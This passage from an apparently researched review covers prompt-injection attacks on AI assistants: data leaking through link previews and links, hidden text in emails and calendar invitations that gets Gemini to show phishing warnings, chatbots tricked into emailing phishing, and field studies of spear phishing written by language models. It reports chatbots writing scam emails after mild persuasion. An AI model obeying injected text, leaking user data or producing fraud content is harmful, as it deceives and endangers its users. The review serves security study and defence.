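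Link previews create a similar problem in messaging apps. Many people now talk to agents such as OpenClaw through Telegram or Slack, which designed their previews for links that people send each other. If an attacker steers the agent into writing a link that contains private data, the preview sends the data as soon as the message arrives. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found OpenClaw exposed in its default Telegram configuration. *Silent Egress* measured the same kind of leak in a local test system.

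OpenClaw has a setting that turns off link previews in Telegram, and PromptArmor reports that this stops the leak. PromptArmor recommends that messaging companies let developers control previews for each conversation, and that agent developers use that control. The agent's developer seems better placed to act first, because it knows that every message comes from a model and can disable previews for all of them. Telegram cannot easily tell whether a message contains text from a steered model.

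### The dispute over clicks

If an application blocks images, ordinary links can still leak the same data when the user clicks them. Vendors and researchers disagree about whether this is a security flaw.

The security company Checkmarx reported one-click leaks in Gemini to Google on October 5, 2025. Google closed the report four days later with the status "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". In its final reply, reprinted in Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, Google said the risk was too slight to track as a security bug. Google subjects product teams to monitoring and escalation for each bug it tracks, which it reserves for more serious problems. Its reward programme covers only flaws that substantially affect users' data.

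Google removes links that its Safe Browsing service lists as malicious. Checkmarx objects that an attacker can register a new site that is not yet on any such list. Checkmarx accepts that a fix may be infeasible, but argues that Google's position leaves users to manage the risk, so somebody should warn them.

Microsoft also declined a Checkmarx report about Copilot Chat in November 2025. It gave three reasons: the attack needed several unusual actions by the user, did not work reliably in different environments, and occurred in a product that displayed warnings. Microsoft also assumes that people at work review the code they choose to run. The demonstration that Checkmarx describes used an image, which loaded automatically and leaked a secret key, so this case is weaker evidence about attacks that need a click. Checkmarx plausibly inferred that Microsoft would not fix the milder version with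 a link either, but Microsoft's reply did not address it.

Other vendors have acted on leaks that require the user to click a link. Superhuman responded to PromptArmor's reports of one-click leaks in its document editor, Coda. GitHub restricted images to trusted domains and added notices about links, according to a summary in Vulners' *GitHub*.

The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, a flaw that the security company Varonis found in Microsoft 365 Copilot and that Microsoft rated critical in June 2026. One click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address made Copilot search the victim's mail and display an image. The browser loaded the image before Microsoft's software had finished making the answer safe. The image request went through Bing, which the content security policy permitted. The attacker could obtain emails, calendar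 entries and still-valid login codes.

Despite Microsoft's rating, SearchLeak scored 6.5 on the standard ten-point severity scale because it required a click. EchoLeak, a 2025 Copilot flaw that required no click, scored 9.3.

SearchLeak does not show that Microsoft was inconsistent. The victim's click started the attack and the rest happened automatically, so Microsoft had specific faults to repair. In the Gemini case, the click itself sends the data, through a link that works as links should. Google could prevent that only by restricting which links Gemini may show, and users want links from an assistant.

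Google therefore has a reasonable case for not treating one-click leaks as an ordinary bug, but doing nothing more about them is harder to defend. A person who clicks "see the full report" has agreed to open a page, and usually doesn't know that the address contains a line from their email. The risk also depends on how often people click such links, which neither Google nor Checkmarx measured. A notice showing the full address before an outside link opens would at least give users a chance to refuse.

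Vendors also change their minds about what counts as a flaw. Willison records that Google dismissed one report of image leaks in Antigravity as "intended behavior". Google later listed data exfiltration on its page for bug hunters as one of the "known issues" it was working to fix. Rehberger likewise said that OpenAI declined to fix the ChatGPT flaw in July 2023, five months before the first fix. A refusal reflects how a vendor ranks a problem at the time, and is poor evidence that the problem is harmless.

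### Limits of the record

These disclosures show that data could leave a product under conditions a researcher set up, but they rarely show that a criminal took anyone's data. *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes the flaw as directly causing harm, but Microsoft says it has no evidence of malicious use. Counting such entries as attacks will overstate the harm.

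The absence of known victims is only mildly reassuring, though. When a browser loads an attacker's image, the request usually goes straight from the user's device to the attacker's site, so the assistant's vendor may have no record of it. The user sees a small picture or nothing at all. ChatGPT's check is an exception because it sends each image address to OpenAI, which can look for suspicious patterns.

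Researchers tend to examine well-known products and publish when an attack works, so the cases are not a random sample. Many researchers also have a commercial interest in the subject. Noma had recently raised $100 million for a platform that secures AI agents, and PromptArmor sells monitoring of the AI in other companies' products. Vendors still confirmed and fixed most of the flaws in the table. But because of how the cases were selected, Microsoft's frequent appearances do not show that its assistants are less safe than a rival's, and a product with no disclosures may be either secure or unexamined.

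Vendors also find flaws that they do not publish, as Anthropic's reply to Paul shows. Rehberger counts dozens of these leaks across the industry since 2023, enough to show that the mistake is common. But nobody knows how many products researchers tested without finding a leak, so we can't use the count to calculate what share of tested products had the flaw.

Success rates in disclosures also need careful interpretation. PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork worked in all five trials, and the same text also succeeded when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7. Five out of five is far above any model's rate in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. But PromptArmor had refined one attack before counting successes, and had placed it in a skill, a file of instructions that the user adds to teach the agent a task. An agent is supposed to follow a skill, so hostile text is much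 more likely to work there than in a stranger's email.

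## Disclosed cases of assistants delivering an attacker's message

A host that blocked every outgoing request would stop the leaks described above, but its assistant could still tell the user something false. In the cases below, an attacker gets an assistant to show or send a message, which causes harm if the reader calls a number, opens a page or types in a password. Researchers got live products to deliver such messages, but none of the researchers tested whether people who didn't know about the test would act on them.

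### False warnings in Gmail summaries

Gemini for Workspace, Google's assistant for its office products, appears in a panel beside Gmail, Slides and Drive, where users ask it to find, summarise or draft things. Martin and Yeung (2024), of the security company HiddenLayer, showed in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation* that an email could determine what appeared in that panel. They sent themselves an email containing instructions hidden from human readers, then asked Gemini about a travel itinerary. Gemini answered with an alert that the user's password had been compromised, and told the user to change it at a web address that imitated Google's.

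Two other products had the same weakness. Gemini in Slides starts summarising as soon as someone opens a presentation, so instructions in the speaker notes altered the summary before the user had asked anything. In Drive, a file shared from another account controlled Gemini's answer when the file's name matched the user's question. Both tests used a harmless joke, a poem based on the lyrics of a 1980s song, in place of a phishing message.

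Google marked the Gmail report "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)." It classified the Slides report the same way and said it already knew of the issue. A summary is supposed to convey what an email contains, which may explain these classifications, but a faithful summary would have attributed the claim about a password problem to the email. Gemini's summary included the claim without attribution, so the reader had no reason to connect it with a stranger.

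A similar flaw became public in July 2025 through 0din, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in generative AI. Figueroa, who manages the programme, credits an unnamed researcher with the discovery in *Phishing For Gemini* (2025), but Kovacs credits Figueroa in *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email*. When the recipient of an email asked Gemini to summarise it, Gemini ended the summary with a warning that the user's Gmail password was compromised and a phone number to call.

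The email needed no link or attachment, and its visible text was harmless. A phone number gets past filters that check only web addresses, and whoever answers the call can ask for the password. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* describes a journalist's own test in which the summary did display a link.

0din rated the social impact as moderate because an attacker could send the email in bulk, but each recipient would still have to ask for a summary and act on it. Figueroa adds that newsletters and automated ticket emails could carry the hidden text, so one hijacked account at a company that sends them might reach thousands of people.

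Figueroa writes that the victim trusts the notice and that spam filters detect "only harmless prose", but the post describes no trial with users or filters. Filters can check for text formatted to be invisible, and Figueroa recommends that organisations configure theirs to do so.

This time Google treated the problem as one to fix, telling Android Authority that it had updated its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links (*Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked*, 2025). Tom's Guide, citing the news site BleepingComputer, reports that some of the defences were still being rolled out. Google now says on a help page that Gemini may warn about risky content, omit the malicious part from its answer, or decline to summarise.

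Google also told Kovacs that it had seen no evidence of attackers using this specific method. That statement deserves more weight than a similar one about leaking images, because both the email and the summary pass through Google's systems, where it could look for the pattern if it keeps suitable records. But the statement covers only this method up to July 2025, and someone who phoned a scammer might never connect the call with a mail summary.

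### Links recommended by an assistant

Attackers can deliver instructions to an assistant through calendar invitations as well as email. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrates attacks on Gemini's web application, its mobile application and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. The researchers attacked only their own accounts. In most of the demonstrations, the instructions were in the title of a calendar invitation, which an attacker could send to anyone whose email address they knew. Depending on the user's settings, Google Calendar may add invitations from strangers automatically, and the researchers expect that most people never change the default.

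A user could have noticed the strange title by opening the calendar, but asking Gemini about upcoming events instead passed the title to the model.

Many of the 14 scenarios involved actions, such as opening an apartment's windows or starting a video call, but in two the assistant delivered the attacker's message. In one, a user asked about meetings, and Google Assistant read out abuse and a false medical diagnosis. In the other, the user thanked the assistant for listing the day's events, and it recommended investing in a project on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, with a clickable link. This recommendation came a turn after the assistant had read the invitation, which makes it harder for a user to guess where it came from.

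The Kickstarter page was genuine, but Nassi and colleagues infer that an attacker could use the same technique to display a link to a site that collects passwords or card numbers. This is plausible because the attacker had already chosen which address Gemini would show. However, the researchers did not test a phishing link, and a link checker may well treat a newly registered site differently from a famous one.

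They nonetheless rated phishing as a "very high" risk, the second highest of six levels. Their method comes from a cybersecurity standard for cars. They score an attack's impact by the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. For phishing, the worst effect was on privacy, which they called critical because victims might give away passwords. They score likelihood by averaging six numbers from 0 to 3, covering the equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation that an attacker needs, how often the opportunity arises, and how much the victim has to do. They then use a table to combine impact and likelihood into a risk level.

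Phishing scored 0 for the victim's part because the victim has to hand over details. It was still rated "likely" because an attacker would need only a laptop, a computing graduate's skills and less than a day. With six factors, the worst possible score on one lowers the average by at most half a point. But an attack that no victim falls for cannot succeed, however easy it is to launch. The rating therefore means that phishing would be easy to attempt and serious if it worked, but it gives very little indication of how often it would work.

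The study reports that 73% of the threats it analysed pose a high to critical risk, but its list puts 10 of 14 threats in that range, which is 71%. The method can also underestimate risk. The researchers put the financial impact of phishing below $1,000 because many countries require a PIN for card payments above $200, but a PIN does not protect victims who make a bank transfer themselves.

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on February 22, 2025. Google asked for 90 days and made three main changes:

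- Gemini asks the user to confirm more kinds of sensitive action.
- Google improved the detection and removal of suspicious links.
- A classifier filters out malicious instructions in content from outside.

Google tested these by rerunning the researchers' scenarios with many variations. In its statement, Google calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on its live products. Nobody outside the research team was a target. Andy Wen, who directs security products for Google Workspace, said in a WIRED report reproduced by the AI Incident Database that attackers had not exploited the flaws.

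Asking the user to confirm actions protects the apartment's windows, but it doesn't stop the assistant from including a false sentence in a reply. Removing links doesn't remove phone numbers. The remaining defenses against a warning like the one in Figueroa's post are the classifier and the model's own training. Google told Nassi and colleagues in late June 2025 that the classifier was deployed, but two weeks later Figueroa called the summary attack still viable. Unless 0din had run its test well before publishing, the classifier either had not reached Gmail's summaries or missed the hidden text.

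The researchers estimate that their proposed safeguards would together lower the phishing risk to medium. One safeguard runs a request twice, with and without the outside content, and asks the user to confirm if the outcomes differ. This should catch an unexpected command to open a window, but it seems much less useful for email summaries, which should change when the email is missing.

### Emails from a company's own chatbot

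A customer service chatbot can send an attacker's message to people who have never spoken to it. Unlike an assistant's user, they may not know that a machine wrote the message.

Many chatbots offer to email visitors a transcript of their chat. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes a company whose chatbot also let people continue the conversation by email. The chatbot did not properly check who was writing, so an attacker could pose as someone else and steer it into emailing that person a phishing message from the company's real support address.

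De Ceukelaire presented the work in 2026 at DEF CON, a security research conference. It earned more than $50,000 in rewards over a few weekends, but that sum covers a range of flaws in customer service agents, so it does not show how many companies had this one. The write-up does not name the companies or say how they fixed their chatbots. It explains that the identity check matters because most security teams would classify a misused transcript feature as useful information rather than an urgent bug.

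Anyone can forge the sender's address on an email, so a chatbot needs some other proof of who is writing before it acts. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) advises companies to list every action their chatbot can take and to ask the vendor how it verifies senders. This is ordinary access control, and a company would need it even if its model never treated data as an instruction.

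Criminals had already abused a similar gap in software that did not depend on AI. In October 2025, the journalist Brian Krebs received thousands of menacing emails within a few hours from the help desks of companies including Discord, NordVPN and The Washington Post (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). All used Zendesk, a customer support service, and had set it to accept requests from anyone. The abusers submitted requests in Krebs's name, and each company's system automatically sent him a notification from the company's own domain. Zendesk limits how fast requests can come in, but the abusers spread theirs across hundreds of companies.

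Those abusers could choose only the subject line of each notification. The chatbot in De Ceukelaire's case wrote the email itself, which gives an attacker much more room to tell a convincing story. The Zendesk episode is evidence that people will exploit a missing check of this kind, in that case for harassment. It doesn't show that anyone has yet done the same with an AI chatbot.

KrebsOnSecurity concludes that the abuse would have been impossible if the companies had validated each address before replying to it. Zendesk recommends accepting requests only from verified users, but says some customers prefer to leave the form open for business reasons. A shop that wants questions from people without an account, for example, could still ask the owner of an address to confirm a request first. The confirmation email would need fixed wording, because otherwise an attacker could put a message in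 that email instead.

A stricter rule is possible where users do log in. Dartmouth's *Email Tool*, a help page for the university's assistant, states that the model can email only the person who is logged in. Each email ends with a footer saying that Dartmouth Chat sent it on that user's behalf. The restriction on recipients prevents the model from emailing strangers even if someone has manipulated it. The footer, which reveals that a machine sent the email, is weaker protection because it relies on the recipient to read it.

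### Borrowed trust

People learn to spot phishing by signs such as an unknown sender, a suspicious link or an unexpected request. A message delivered by an assistant can lack these signs because it appears in a panel or at an address that people already trust.

| Usual warning sign | Alert in a mail summary | Link in an assistant's reply | Email from a company's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown sender | The alert appears in Google's own panel | The reply comes from the user's assistant | The address is the company's real one |
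| Suspicious link or attachment | The original email needs neither | The link appears in the assistant's answer | The email may contain a link |
| Unexpected contact | The user asked for the summary | The user was already talking to the assistant | The email is unexpected, unless the person recently contacted the company |

Technical checks can fail for the same reason. Mail systems can test whether a server had permission to send on behalf of a domain. An email from a company's own support system should pass even if an attacker persuaded the company to send it, because the company did send it and the test wasn't designed to identify who persuaded it to.

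A fake warning about a Google password is more dangerous in a Gmail summary because readers might expect to see such a warning in a panel run by Google. The same warning in a stranger's email would have to imitate Google's name and design, and might get them wrong.

Nassi and colleagues anticipate the objection that users should know better than to enter confidential details on an untrusted website. They answer that people implicitly trust Google's assistant in a way they do not trust emails or text messages, and so may be more willing to follow its link, particularly if the assistant urges them to.

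The argument is reasonable, but the study contains no data on it, and there are reasons to doubt it. A password alert is out of place at the end of a summary of, say, a sales offer, and some readers would notice. People who have caught an assistant making mistakes may check its claims more carefully than they would check an email from their bank. Someone who relies on Gemini to list their meetings may still hesitate to give it a password. Finding out how far people follow a compromised assistant requires experiments like the one Li and colleagues ran.

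The chatbot email depends on a weaker assumption, since its recipient only has to trust a company's genuine address, not an AI system. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire showed that such an email could be sent, but they did not measure how many recipients would believe it.

Showing readers where a statement came from can reduce the trust an attacker's message gains by appearing in an assistant's answer. Figueroa suggests that providers visually separate generated text from source material and let users ask why a line appeared. In the Gmail case, that would have shown that the warning came from the email. Figueroa also advises organisations to teach staff that Gemini's summaries are not authoritative security alerts. Staff can then ignore the phone number in a summary and check their account settings directly, without having to judge whether the alert looks genuine.

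## Field experiments with phishing emails written by language models

The harm a deceptive message does depends on how many people act on it. Researchers have measured this for ordinary phishing emails by sending harmless ones to real inboxes and recording the click-through rate, the share of recipients who click the link. The emails appeared to come from strangers, not from an assistant the recipients already trusted, so the rates don't carry over directly to the Gmail and chatbot cases. They still indicate roughly how much a language model helps a scammer by writing well, and how much it helps by looking people up and tailoring each message to its recipient (spear phishing).

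### Emails tailored to university staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes the largest experiment on tailored emails. It covered 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of the university's regular phishing training. Starting with only each employee's work email address, the researchers searched the web for information about that person and found some for 4,010 people (52%). Language models used the results to write the tailored emails.

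Everyone else received one of two generic emails, either a fake password reset for the university's file-sharing service, written by a person, or an invitation to a survey about internal communication, written by a language model. The tailored emails mostly offered things like conference places, seminars and research collaborations. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote tailored emails to 100 randomly chosen people, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

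| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored, written by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored, written by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give the first rate as 10.0% of emails sent. They conclude that tailoring emails with a language model almost triples the click rate.

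That comparison mixes two populations, because the search had found nothing about most recipients of the generic emails. These people clicked on only 3.6% of them, perhaps because some rarely opened their mailboxes. The researchers had also sent generic emails to a random sample of people with public information, who clicked on 5.9% (32 of 547). Tailoring therefore raised the click rate among people with public information by a factor of about 1.8. Allowing for chance, the true factor probably lies between 1.25 and 2.5.

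The same correction weakens the evidence that staff may have learned to recognise password-reset phishing. Two such emails in the university's 2024 training drew clicks from 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients, compared with 4.1% in the new experiment. Among people with public information, however, the new rate was 4.9%, close to the lower of the earlier figures. Czybik and colleagues also mention holidays and inactive accounts as possible causes of the drop.

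Staff knew that training emails were coming and had instructions to delete anything suspicious, which probably reduced clicks. The researchers had also set the university's spam filter to let their emails through, which could have increased clicks. This may not have mattered much, since the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when they tested it. The link led to a page of advice about phishing, so nobody entered a password. The experiment therefore measured willingness to open a link, and only some of those who clicked would have gone on to disclose anything.

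The models were small open ones that the researchers could run on their own hardware. Czybik and colleagues treat the 10% as a lower bound for what an attacker could achieve and the researcher's 24% as an upper bound. The lower bound is reasonable, but 24% is not an upper bound, because a better model could exceed what one person achieved in seven minutes, and models have improved a great deal since.

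### More information, fewer clicks

The tailored emails were least effective against the people the search had found the most information about. Czybik and colleagues grouped recipients by the length of the profile that a model had compiled about them. The click rate was 12.7% for short profiles, 12.1% for medium ones and 6.3% for long ones.

The researchers attribute the drop to how the models used the facts they were given. They say that a model with few facts repeated them, which kept the email close to the recipient's work, while a model with many facts paraphrased them and drifted off the subject. The measurements are consistent with this explanation, but the differences are small. The typical email reused 17% of the profile's words for people with long profiles and 18% for the others.

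Another possibility is that people with a large public presence are more careful, but then they should also have clicked less on the generic emails. They clicked on 5.5% of them, the same rate as people with short profiles. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because each rate is based on ten clicks. The topic may also matter, because well-known academics get many invitations to conferences and collaborations and may ignore another one without suspecting fraud.

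Czybik and colleagues advise organisations to publish fewer unnecessary personal details. However, their results suggest that shortening a long profile might not help, and could even make the remaining facts easier for a model to use. Models could not tailor emails to people with no public information, but a university can hardly hide the names and roles of its staff.

Only 19 people completed a survey after clicking. Those who had received the models' tailored emails reported little pressure to click. If this pattern holds in larger samples, people who follow advice to watch for urgent demands would miss many of these emails.

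### The figures of 54% and 12%

Some reports give much higher click rates. *SoK*, a review of 56 studies by Chen, Wu and colleagues, revised in August 2026, cites an industry report that AI-enabled phishing reaches click rates of up to 54%, compared with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. These figures most likely come from an experiment with 101 volunteers that reported the same two numbers. If so, they are based on a few dozen people at universities and are weak evidence about real campaigns.

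In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided these volunteers into four groups.

| Email | Clicked | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control group) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| One text by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Tailored by a model | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
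| Tailored by a model, with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

For a rate *p* measured on *n* people, the margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a rate of 54% among 25 people, it is about 20 percentage points in either direction. The intervals in the table use Wilson's formula, which works better for small groups and low rates.

The model's emails clearly did better than the control email, since their intervals do not overlap. The experiment is too small to establish Heiding and colleagues' other conclusion, that the model performed on par with human experts. The true difference between the two could be up to 28 points in either direction.

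The control email was also a weak basis for comparison. The researchers took spam from their own inboxes and toned it down until email programs accepted it. The email offered a place at a research workshop for $320. In the version that Heiding and colleagues reproduce, the workshop started in February 2024, but the experts' email gave a November 2024 deadline, so the control email was probably months out of date when it arrived. The other emails offered students a chance to join a research project for free. That offer might attract more students than a $320 workshop even if the email was badly written and the workshop email was written well.

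The choice of participants probably raised the rates for the research offers. Heiding and colleagues recruited them through campus flyers and university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers stated their university and field and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, without knowing that the study was about phishing. They were therefore expecting relevant emails from strangers, and students are likely to be interested in research positions. The staff in Braunschweig, by contrast, had been told to delete suspicious mail, so the gap between 54% and 10% doesn't show that one set of models wrote much better than the other.

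A formatting mistake may also have affected the experts' result. In 11 of their 24 emails, it turned much of the text into a link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The sample is too small to show that the mistake caused the difference, but the possibility makes comparisons with the experts' emails less certain.

However, the click rate among people who read the email could be well above 54%. Only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their reward within a week, so some of the others may never have opened the email.

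The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, June 2026), reports the same click rates. Despite the later date, its results describe models from 2024.

### Older volunteers and willing chatbots

In September 2025, Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* described a test on 108 older volunteers in California. Reporters had chatbots write several dozen scam emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Heiding sent each volunteer one to three of them. About 11% of the volunteers clicked, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 18%.

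Reuters compares this with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients' test emails fooled employees 5.8% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 11% is a share of people and Proofpoint's figure is a share of emails. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, report 12 successes from 268 emails, or 4.5%, slightly below Proofpoint's rate. The test included no human-written emails, so it cannot show whether the chatbots wrote better scams than people do.

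Reuters notes that choosing the most persuasive emails may have raised the rate. Heiding and Lermen think the rate may have been too low, because the volunteers knew they were in a study of emails and received several within a few days. Both effects are plausible, and the data don't show which was larger.

The lack of clicks on emails from ChatGPT and DeepSeek does not show that those chatbots are worse at deception. ChatGPT's emails went out only 33 times, and if the true click rate were 4.5%, there would be about a one-in-five chance of no clicks. Reuters also cautions against using the test to compare chatbots.

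The reporters also recorded how ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI responded to requests for scam text. The chatbots mostly refused when a request was clearly meant to defraud older people, but all six produced deceptive emails after mild persuasion or when given an innocent-sounding reason. Grok refused one request, then granted it in a new conversation a few minutes later. ChatGPT and Meta AI were similarly inconsistent with another request, which Claude and Gemini refused every time.

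Google retrained Gemini after Reuters reported what the model had written. Anthropic said it may suspend or ban users it catches creating scams. Catching them matters because refusals that vary from one conversation to another do little to stop someone who can ask again.

Heiding and colleagues point out that a good phishing email and a legitimate email may differ only in the sender's intentions. For example, a real charity and a fake one may want the same email. Models can refuse openly fraudulent requests with little effect on honest users, but refusing every request for a persuasive email with a link would block much ordinary work.

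### Ratings instead of clicks

Two studies from 2026 asked people to judge emails on a screen. This method lets researchers test the effect of personal details, such as a colleague's name, without deceiving anyone at work, but it measures people's opinions of emails rather than their behaviour.

For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) recruited 180 working adults in the United States, who supplied facts about their jobs. GPT-4o wrote two emails for each person at each of four levels of detail. The first level used only the recipient's workplace. The second added their name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the fourth added a colleague and a shared project.

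From the lowest level to the highest, the average rating for how convincing the emails were rose from 56.6 to 64.3 out of 100. The share of answers in which people said they would open the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. That share was about 36% at both middle levels, so most of the increase came at the fourth level.

More detail did not always make the emails more convincing. Participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, such as a mention of lesson plans to someone who did not write any. These mistakes would probably be more common in a real attack, because an attacker would have to find the facts that the participants had supplied themselves. Some participants also said that they would normally receive that kind of request by phone or in a workplace chat.

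Greater detail also made people less likely to report the email. Among those who did not choose to open the link, the share who would report it fell from 37% to 28%, while the share who would delete it rose. This matters because a report can protect a whole organisation rather than just the person who deletes the email.

The participants knew that every email was a phishing simulation, yet they chose to open the link 37% of the time. Real employees who knew this would presumably open far fewer links. The differences between levels are informative, but the percentages are not reliable forecasts of real clicks.

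*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) compared real phishing emails with emails that language models tailored using public Instagram posts. Seventy people rated how suspicious the emails seemed on a five-point scale. The models' emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. Participants who saw the models' emails rated them slightly less suspicious than harmless office emails, which averaged 3.11.

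However, the raters were not the people the emails referred to. They could see that an email looked personal but could not tell whether its details were right, so they could not notice the kind of mistake that made Francia and colleagues' participants suspicious. The harmless emails came from the archive of Enron, an American company that collapsed in 2001, and old office emails may look odd to a stranger who lacks the context. The study gives good evidence that models can write phishing emails that look less like phishing, but weak evidence about how often the targets would fall for them.

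### Better prose or better information

A language model can help a scammer by writing more persuasive text, and a search tool can help by supplying facts that make an email relevant to its recipient. To measure these effects separately, an experiment has to change one and keep the other the same. An ideal design would have four groups of emails, written by either a person or a model, with or without facts about the recipient. All four would use the same pretext and the same kind of sender.

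Czybik and colleagues come closest to this design. The following rates include only people with public information.

| Writer | Generic email | Tailored email |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.9% (14 of 283) | 24.2% (24 of 99) |
| Language model | 6.8% (18 of 264) | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) |

For generic emails, the difference between the writers could easily be due to chance. Neither people nor models did consistently better in the earlier studies that Czybik and colleagues review. In one with 112 participants, GPT-4's emails had click rates of up to 44%, while emails that people wrote using psychological techniques reached 79%. In another, with 9,129 recipients, a model's emails could match those written by people, and in a third, with 36,699, model-written emails sometimes did better than traditional phishing.

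So a model's prose seems to add little when the scammer already writes well. Fluent text could make a much larger difference for a scammer who writes poorly or does not know the recipient's language, but none of these experiments compared a model with such a scammer.

Tailoring raised the click rate about fivefold for the researcher and by about half for the models. The researcher had the same information as the models and used the same sender identities, so much of the gap between the researcher's 24% and the models' 10% must come from choosing the right fact from the search results and building a believable message around it.

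The Braunschweig experiment does not separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of the pretext. The generic emails concerned a password and a survey, while the tailored ones offered academic opportunities, which may attract more clicks even without personal facts. The study by Heiding and colleagues gives some reason to suspect this. Its experts sent one text about research positions to their whole group, and it drew as many clicks as emails that a model had tailored to individuals. Sending a generic conference invitation to a random part of the Braunschweig staff would have shown how much the personal facts added.

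Francia and colleagues' design is better for measuring the effect of information. They kept the model and the recipients the same while changing the amount of detail, although the model could choose a different pretext each time. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cannot separate the effect of information from that of fluency, since their models' emails were both more personal and better written than the real phishing emails. They argue that the advantage comes mainly from personal context, because the gap was largest for qualities such as personalisation. But the language models that scored the emails classed nearly all of the model-written ones as natural language, compared with 51% of the real phishing emails. That gap is also large, so fluency may explain a good part of the lower suspicion.

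### The price of a tailored email

Tailoring phishing emails used to be expensive. Czybik and colleagues estimated that searching and writing with models cost about three cents per email, and each email took 45 seconds on a single graphics processor. At these emails' click rate, that is about 29 cents per click. The researcher's emails had a higher click rate but took seven minutes each, or about 29 minutes of skilled work per click.

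Heiding and colleagues report a similar cost of about four cents per email. Doing the same job by hand for four people took them about 34 minutes per person. Research took about 70% of the time in both studies, so most of the saving comes from automating the search, which a model that could only write would leave to the scammer.

From these costs, Heiding and colleagues calculate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable for large audiences. The estimate relies on generous assumptions. They count 30 minutes of expert work for every recipient, although in the experiment one text served the whole group of 24. That works out to 75 seconds per person, close to the one minute they allow for an automated email. They reply, in effect, that one text would not suit a larger and more varied audience, which is fair but untested. They also had no data on how many clicks lead to a payment,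 so they used rates from ordinary online marketing, between 0.6% and 7.9%. An attacker who had to pay for developing the system would break even at about 2,900 recipients with the highest rate and 54,000 with the lowest.

A higher click rate also helps some attackers less than others. Someone who needs only one account at a large organisation can send a generic email to many people. If each of 100 recipients has an independent 5.9% chance of clicking, at least one click is almost certain. Tailoring helps more when the attacker is targeting a particular person, or when sending many emails would attract attention. Models can also write a different email for each recipient, which makes it harder for filters to recognise a campaign by its wording.

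### Models as detectors

Language models can also help detect phishing. In tests from 2024, Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious each of 381 emails was. It flagged 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. In a smaller trial, models recognised phishing better when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked about its purpose.

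The detection rate is impressive, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%. At that rate, someone who receives 60 legitimate emails a day would get nine false warnings a day, and people soon learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

The set of phishing emails also favoured the detector. About 300 of the 363 came from the researchers' own system, 250 of them addressed to invented people. Claude did worst on the 53 ordinary phishing emails from public collections and an author's inbox, catching only 81%, and nearly all of its misses were among these. Today's models would probably do better, but a convincing test would need thousands of legitimate emails from real inboxes, as well as emails written to mislead the detector, since a model that reads an attacker's text is vulnerable to prompt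 injection. Testing whether a model can recognise a phishing email when asked also doesn't show how an agent acts when it receives one during a task.

A provider can also look for phishing before an email is written by checking users' requests to the model. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tested three open safety filters on 1,750 requests for spear phishing. With default settings, the filters caught 0%, 12% and 19% of the requests. After the researchers added a description of the warning signs and a few examples, they caught between 84% and 96%. These rates cover only malicious requests. A filter that blocked everything would score 100%, so a provider would also need to know how many legitimate requests the stricter settings refuse.

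## Studies of people who work with a compromised assistant

Li and colleagues argue that people become less vigilant with an agent they have given a task. To test this, they built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform that measures how often people notice that an attacker is steering their assistant.

### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

Li and colleagues recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About half used language models every day, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Each person did three of nine tasks, with realistic materials such as a working mail program. The tasks took 20 to 25 minutes, and the whole session, including surveys and a tutorial, lasted about 40 minutes. The instructions encouraged people to concentrate on the task and did not mention attacks.

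Every task included an attack on the agent. The attacks succeeded 98.9% of the time in trial runs with GPT-4o, the model chosen for the experiment, so nearly all participants worked with an agent that was misleading them or leaking data.

| Task | What the compromised agent did |
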